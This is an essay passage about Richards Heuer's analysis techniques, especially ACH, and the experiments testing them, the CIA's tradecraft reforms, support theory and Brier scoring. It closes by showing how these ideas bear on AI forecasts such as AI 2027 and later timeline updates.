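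Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock make a broader version of this objection in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures, such as ACH, that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The critics argue that a technique meant to counter one bias, such as overconfidence, can push analysts into the opposite one, and that intelligence agencies have no measure that would reveal this. They also doubt that dividing a problem into rows and columns makes judgments more reliable, since each added judgment is another chance for error.

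Analysts do have a partial check when their hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, because the probabilities should then add up to 100 percent. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained in 1994 why they often add up to more. According to their support theory, people judge how likely a hypothesis is by comparing the support they see for it with the support they see for its alternative:

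P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here *s* is the strength of the support. People usually see less support for a group of possibilities than the combined support they see for its members one by one, partly because naming the members reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose four hypotheses each have a support of 1, but any three of them, lumped together as "something else," have a support of only 2. Each hypothesis then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent, and the four add up to 133 percent.

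In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated on average that 58 percent of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Other people judged the components separately and gave 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. Mandel found a larger discrepancy in undergraduates' forecasts of terrorism. Their estimates for attacks by Al Qaeda and for attacks by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole.

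Experts make the same mistake. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for a country's possible futures. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave those futures could add up to more than 100 percent. The totals were more inflated among specialists who were more willing to consider several points of view, so the open-mindedness that Heuer's tools encourage did not prevent the error.

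After estimating the probabilities of competing hypotheses, analysts can adjust them to total 100 percent. If four estimates are 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, subtracting 5 points from each brings the total down from 120 to 100, but the analysts still won't know which estimate was inflated. An analyst who has explored only one scenario, as in thinking backwards, has no total to check.

### Tests of ACH

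ACH is the only one of Heuer's tools that researchers have tested repeatedly. Most of the tests concern confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a 2000 paper, and the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he had found a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes his results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

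Cheikes and his colleagues ran their own experiment, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published as a journal article under the same title. The participants were 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They studied the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three possible explanations were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had caused a spark, or that the gun captain had planted a device. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the explanations by how likely each seemed. Twelve participants used an ACH matrix.

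The researchers measured whether people who favored an explanation then saw more support for it in the next batch of evidence. Among participants without experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, so ACH seemed to reduce the bias considerably. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each of the four groups had only five or seven people. The calculation also treated several correlations from the same people as independent, so even the result for the inexperienced participants is less certain than it looks.

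This experiment comes closer than the others to testing availability, because the researchers wrote the early material to make ramming and sabotage the easiest explanations to visualize. In the researchers' assessment, friction had the least evidence against it by the end. Average confidence in friction rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points with ACH and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it, but the difference between the groups was not significant, and both groups still ranked ramming first. The early evidence also favored ramming and sabotage, so participants may have stuck with them either because they were easy to picture or because they looked strong first.

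Mandel and his colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts, a randomly chosen half of whom had first received half a day of ACH training. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using twelve clues such as his age and the languages he spoke. They knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and how large each tribe was, so there was a correct answer. If the clues are independent, the man has a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a smaller chance of belonging to each of the others. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

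| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Analysts who chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Analysts who used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. ACH helped analysts recognize which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100 percent in both groups, as support theory predicts.

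The neglect of base rates matters most for availability because people who judge by memorable cases already tend to overlook base rates. In this task, the clues alone slightly favor the Acanda tribe (36 percent) over the Conda (33 percent). The answer changes only when an analyst considers that 5 percent of the population is Acanda and 30 percent is Conda.

Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent. After the adjustment, the two groups were about equally accurate.

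A defender of ACH could object that most of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, while 19 weighed the evidence on both sides, arguably a more sensible approach. The experiment therefore shows what analysts do after a short course, not what ACH would achieve if they applied it strictly.

The task was also unusually simple because it supplied every hypothesis and probability. Dhami and her colleagues reply that ACH should have worked better on a simple problem than on the messy ones analysts face. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence. But the analysts did not have to think of overlooked hypotheses, which is where ACH has the best chance of correcting for availability.

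The little evidence on that point is not encouraging. Dhami and her colleagues describe research with 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. *The CACHE study* (2008), by Convertino, Billman and colleagues, found stronger confirmation bias in groups of like-minded people than in groups with mixed views. That supports Heuer's advice to involve people with different perspectives, but every group used ACH software, so the study cannot show whether the matrix helped.

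Later experiments have mostly not supported ACH. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) tested ACH with sources of varying reliability, as in real intelligence work, and found that it did not improve probability judgments.

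Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, identified six experiments in seven articles. They concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. The samples listed in a reader's notes on the review, posted on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2024), add up to 685 people, of whom only 69 were intelligence analysts.

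None of the experiments described here varied how easily an event came to mind and then checked whether ACH weakened the effect. Researchers could test this directly by giving some analysts a vivid recent precedent and others a dull one, with the same base rate, and checking whether ACH brought their estimates closer together.

ACH still has defenders. Stephen Coulthart, in a review published in 2017, before the experiment with the 50 analysts, judged it effective and its evidence base "highly credible." Mandel and his colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small and their results equivocal. The reader on Hypothesis suggests that analysts may show little confirmation bias in experiments because Heuer's work has already made them wary of it. This is possible, but the effect would come from his teaching in general, not from the matrix. Heuer claimed that ACH guarantees an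 appropriate process, not a correct answer. He also claimed that colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find exactly where they differ, a benefit the accuracy tests do not measure.

Researchers have tried similar tools on language models. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets of their own. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of sets that might refute it. Instructions designed for people raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The study tested for confirmation bias and did not involve ACH.

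*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 988 cases from fields such as finance and accident investigation, with the experts' conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. The effects of structured analytic techniques, including ACH, varied by model. Unlike the British analysts, the models had to generate the hypotheses themselves, but the study scored only the hypotheses' quality and did not measure whether familiar or vivid ones crowded out the rest.

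## Influence on intelligence agencies and on AI forecasters

The CIA was teaching Heuer's ideas well before his book came out. Davis writes in his introduction to the book that the officials who set up new courses for analysts in the 1980s based their lesson plans partly on Heuer's articles. Davis helped run one of these courses, a seminar on intelligence successes and failures. CIA director William Casey had asked for it so that analysts could at least learn from their own mistakes.

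In 1984 James Bruce invited Heuer, who had by then retired, to a CIA conference on deception. Heuer then helped to develop the agency's week-long course on the subject and taught it for several years. Bruce recalls in the CIA obituary that a recent graduate used ACH to show that Libya had tricked US analysts into believing that an accidental fire at its Rabta chemical weapons plant had cost it a weapons capability. Unlike the experiments on ACH, this was a real case, but the account comes from one of the course's organizers and concerns deception, not availability.

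### Heuer among the CIA's reformers

Davis names four people who did the most for the quality of CIA analysis: Sherman Kent, Robert Gates, Douglas MacEachin and Heuer. Kent, a Yale historian, led the CIA's Board of National Estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s. He wanted analysts to study foreign affairs with the methods of science, and he fought against vague expressions of probability. According to Davis, Kent knew about what psychologists now call cognitive bias but wrote little about how to overcome it.

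Gates ran the Directorate of Intelligence from 1982 to 1986. He told analysts to separate what they knew from what they believed, and sent back drafts that lacked evidence. Standards rose, but analysts had few guidelines for meeting them. MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, spent weekends reading papers the directorate had published. He judged that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument and that another third had a flawed one. He required analysts to state the assumptions their conclusions depended on, which he called "linchpins." He also had his standards built into a new course, Tradecraft 2000, which nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers took in 1996 and 1997.

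Heuer's distinctive contribution was to use experimental psychology to explain why capable people with good information still make mistakes. Davis sees Heuer's influence in the readings, case studies and exercises of Tradecraft 2000. Heuer may also have influenced MacEachin directly. In 1980 Heuer urged managers to encourage papers that set out their assumptions and chains of inference, and MacEachin writes in the foreword to Heuer's book that he first read Heuer about 18 years earlier. But Davis says only that the two men's ideas were similar or compatible.

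Davis taught these ideas and pressed the CIA to adopt them. In his introduction to Heuer's book, he calls for uniform standards based on it. He was Heuer's colleague and admirer, and his evidence shows what the CIA taught, but not whether its analysts made better judgments afterwards.

### After September 11 and Iraq

The failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs made analytic method a political issue. The Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted in a report by the research institute RAND, found that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or unsupported, and blamed "a series of failures, particularly in analytic tradecraft."

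Bruce says that structured analytic techniques emerged in response to these failures, with ACH at their core. The intelligence agencies also adopted common standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the nine tradecraft standards in the directive's 2015 version, none of which mentions a cognitive bias. Among other things, analysts must explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and include "analysis of alternatives." Heuer had asked for all three, but Gates had also insisted on separating facts from opinions and presenting alternative futures, so Heuer doesn't deserve all the credit.

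The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose public version dates from March 2009, gives availability one sentence, which restates Heuer's definition. The sentence appears under "estimating probabilities" in the list of biases that opens the primer. Three of the list's four headings closely match the titles of Heuer's chapters 10, 11 and 12. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes itself as a companion to the CIA primer, so the CIA's Sherman Kent School had produced a version by March 2008.

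*A Tradecraft Primer* then presents twelve techniques, grouped by whether they make an argument clearer, challenge the prevailing view or stimulate new ideas. It does not assign one to availability. "What If?" analysis is the best match for outcomes that are hard to imagine. Like Heuer's "thinking backwards," it starts by assuming that an unexpected event has happened, and both can make the event seem too likely. The obvious remedy for the opposite error, overestimating the likelihood of an event because it is memorable, is to count similar cases, but that is not one of the twelve techniques.

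Heuer and Randolph Pherson expanded the set of techniques in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), which has had later editions. In a passage that *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces, they offer "no formula for always getting it right" but argue that the techniques can make errors less frequent and less severe. The main problem they describe there, as in the CIA primer, is the unquestioned mental model. This focus leaves availability as one item among many, but it fits the Iraq estimate, where analysts had assumed that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs.

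Outside the agencies, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace structured techniques to Heuer's "pioneering writings" and report that introductory classes for analysts include them. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on intelligence analysis. In livebetter's *Science & Intelligence Analysis*, he credits Heuer with seeing early what behavioral science could offer the field.

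### Readers among AI forecasters

There is much less evidence that Heuer influenced people who forecast AI. The clearest evidence is *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of “Psychology of Intelligence Analysis”*, which the user Raemon posted in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk discuss reasoning and forecasting. Raemon likened Heuer's book to a version of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for CIA analysts and did not find its overall suggestions very surprising.

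Raemon's post on Heuer's book concentrates on chapter 5, about whether more information improves judgment, and does not discuss availability. It describes an experiment in which eight horserace handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, using first 5, then 10, 20 and 40 items of information about each horse. Their average accuracy did not change, but their confidence rose steadily. A forecasting project managed by Ozzie Gooen produced a write-up on how to get people to make consistent judgments, which referred readers to Raemon's description of the book.

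Heuer's book also appears in class notes on the history of forecasting, next to *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), an essay by the CIA analyst Bobby W. The notes list standard remedies for several biases, including overconfidence, anchoring and hindsight bias, but not for availability.

These traces show that a few people in forecasting circles knew the book, but not that it changed how anyone forecasts AI. Researchers who tested ACH on language models clearly knew of Heuer's techniques, but they were studying how models reason, not predicting what AI will be able to do. Many AI forecasters worry about the errors Heuer described, but they could have learned about them from Kahneman and Tversky, or from Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research many of them follow closely.

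### Base rates and scores

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The main rival to Heuer's approach therefore also came out of efforts to improve intelligence work. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviewed the results for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, but did not mention Heuer.

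Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. The organizers graded them with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the version they used is:

Brier score = 2(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time averages 0.32, while one who always says 50 percent gets 0.5.

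In chapter 12, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer recommends that analysts put a percentage or odds in parentheses after phrases that express uncertainty. He describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30 percent. A colleague who had helped to write the article thought the chance was about 80 percent, and both believed they agreed until someone asked for figures. The tournament also used numerical probabilities, and it scored them, so forecasters could find out whether events they had given an 80 percent chance happened about 80 percent of the time.

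The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and covered base rates, common biases and ways of combining estimates. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The trained group also made more forecasts per question, so part of the gain may have come from greater effort. But Kokotajlo reports that the training also seemed to have a direct effect.

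When trained forecasters explained their forecasts, they could tag the principles they had used. Only the tag "comparison classes," which means looking at how often similar events have happened, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo cautions in a footnote that questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier, which would explain the correlation even if using comparison classes did not improve the forecasts.

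Starting from a comparison class is a more direct answer to availability than anything in Heuer's section on the subject. A forecaster who asks how many governments of a certain kind have fallen in the past fifty years no longer depends on the two or three coups she remembers. Heuer understood the value of base rates. In chapter 12 he describes a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian and is right 80 percent of the time in tests. If 85 percent of the jets in the area are Vietnamese, the chance that this one was Cambodian is only 41 percent:

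(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

But he presents this as a separate error from availability.

One problem with comparison classes is that someone must choose them. Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on "reference class tennis," in which each side insists that its own set of similar cases is the right one. The availability heuristic can also affect the choice, since the first class to come to mind may be the most familiar one, much as the policymakers Ernest May described seized on the first analogy they thought of.

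The difficulty is greatest for events with no close precedent, such as machines taking over AI research. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the tournament provides no direct evidence about such events. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast about five years ahead, and a top forecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought the arrival of new technologies was very hard to predict. Kokotajlo still concluded that people should use comparison classes far more than they naturally would.

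### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027, one of the best-known AI forecasts. Published in April 2025, it is a detailed story of how companies might automate AI research and develop superhuman AI within a few years. Heuer had warned about this kind of scenario, and Kokotajlo had recognized the danger in his 2019 review. There he called storytelling "unpromising" as a forecasting method when used by itself, and cited Tetlock's point that people give vivid stories too much probability.

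While estimating the chances that various causes would lead to human extinction, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo noticed that his answers were heading for a total above 100 percent and had to lower them all. He wrote that if he had considered only a few causes, he would have come away too confident in those few. Heuer's account of scenarios predicts this error, and Kokotajlo caught it by using explicit numbers and a full list of alternatives.

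AI 2027 defends its scenario format on its website, saying that working out a whole story reveals missed questions and connections, and can show that a possibility is more or less likely than it had seemed. It adds that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Heuer had recommended imagining unlikely events for a similar reason, while noting that the exercise itself makes those events seem more likely.

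AI 2027 is so detailed that it is very unlikely to come true as written. Even if the story had only twenty steps, each 90 percent likely once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 12 percent chance. That is a good reason not to treat it as a timetable, but superhuman AI could still arrive soon by another route.

Critics have also disputed the calculations behind such forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced AI 2027, initially based its later forecasting model on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding. They also write that people strongly disagree about how fast the trend in task length will accelerate, and that different assumptions can produce "vastly different predictions."

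The project's forecast dates have moved considerably. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a more advanced system, able to replace the best human AI researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

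Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

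They then estimated the arrival of the AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
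| Running the project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the current speedup | February 2027 |

These estimates extend measured trends and do not depend on how easily anyone can picture the AI 2027 story. In his 2019 review, Kokotajlo noted that simple extrapolations outperformed every group of human experts in Tetlock's earlier study. But the agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence concerns a single company.

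Other forecasters read the evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain skeptical. These sources do not show that availability explains any of their forecasts. A vivid scenario might make its authors too confident, but skeptics might also doubt an event because they have never seen anything like it.

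Heuer's advice on scenarios is also useful to readers of the November forecast. The forecast's prediction for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Readers can easily treat that assumption as settled, which is one of the shortcuts Heuer described. A reader might put the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at 70 percent if there is no slowdown, and the chance of no slowdown at 80 percent. If a slowdown would rule out arrival that year, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, but a reader who forgets the assumption will still put it at 70 percent.
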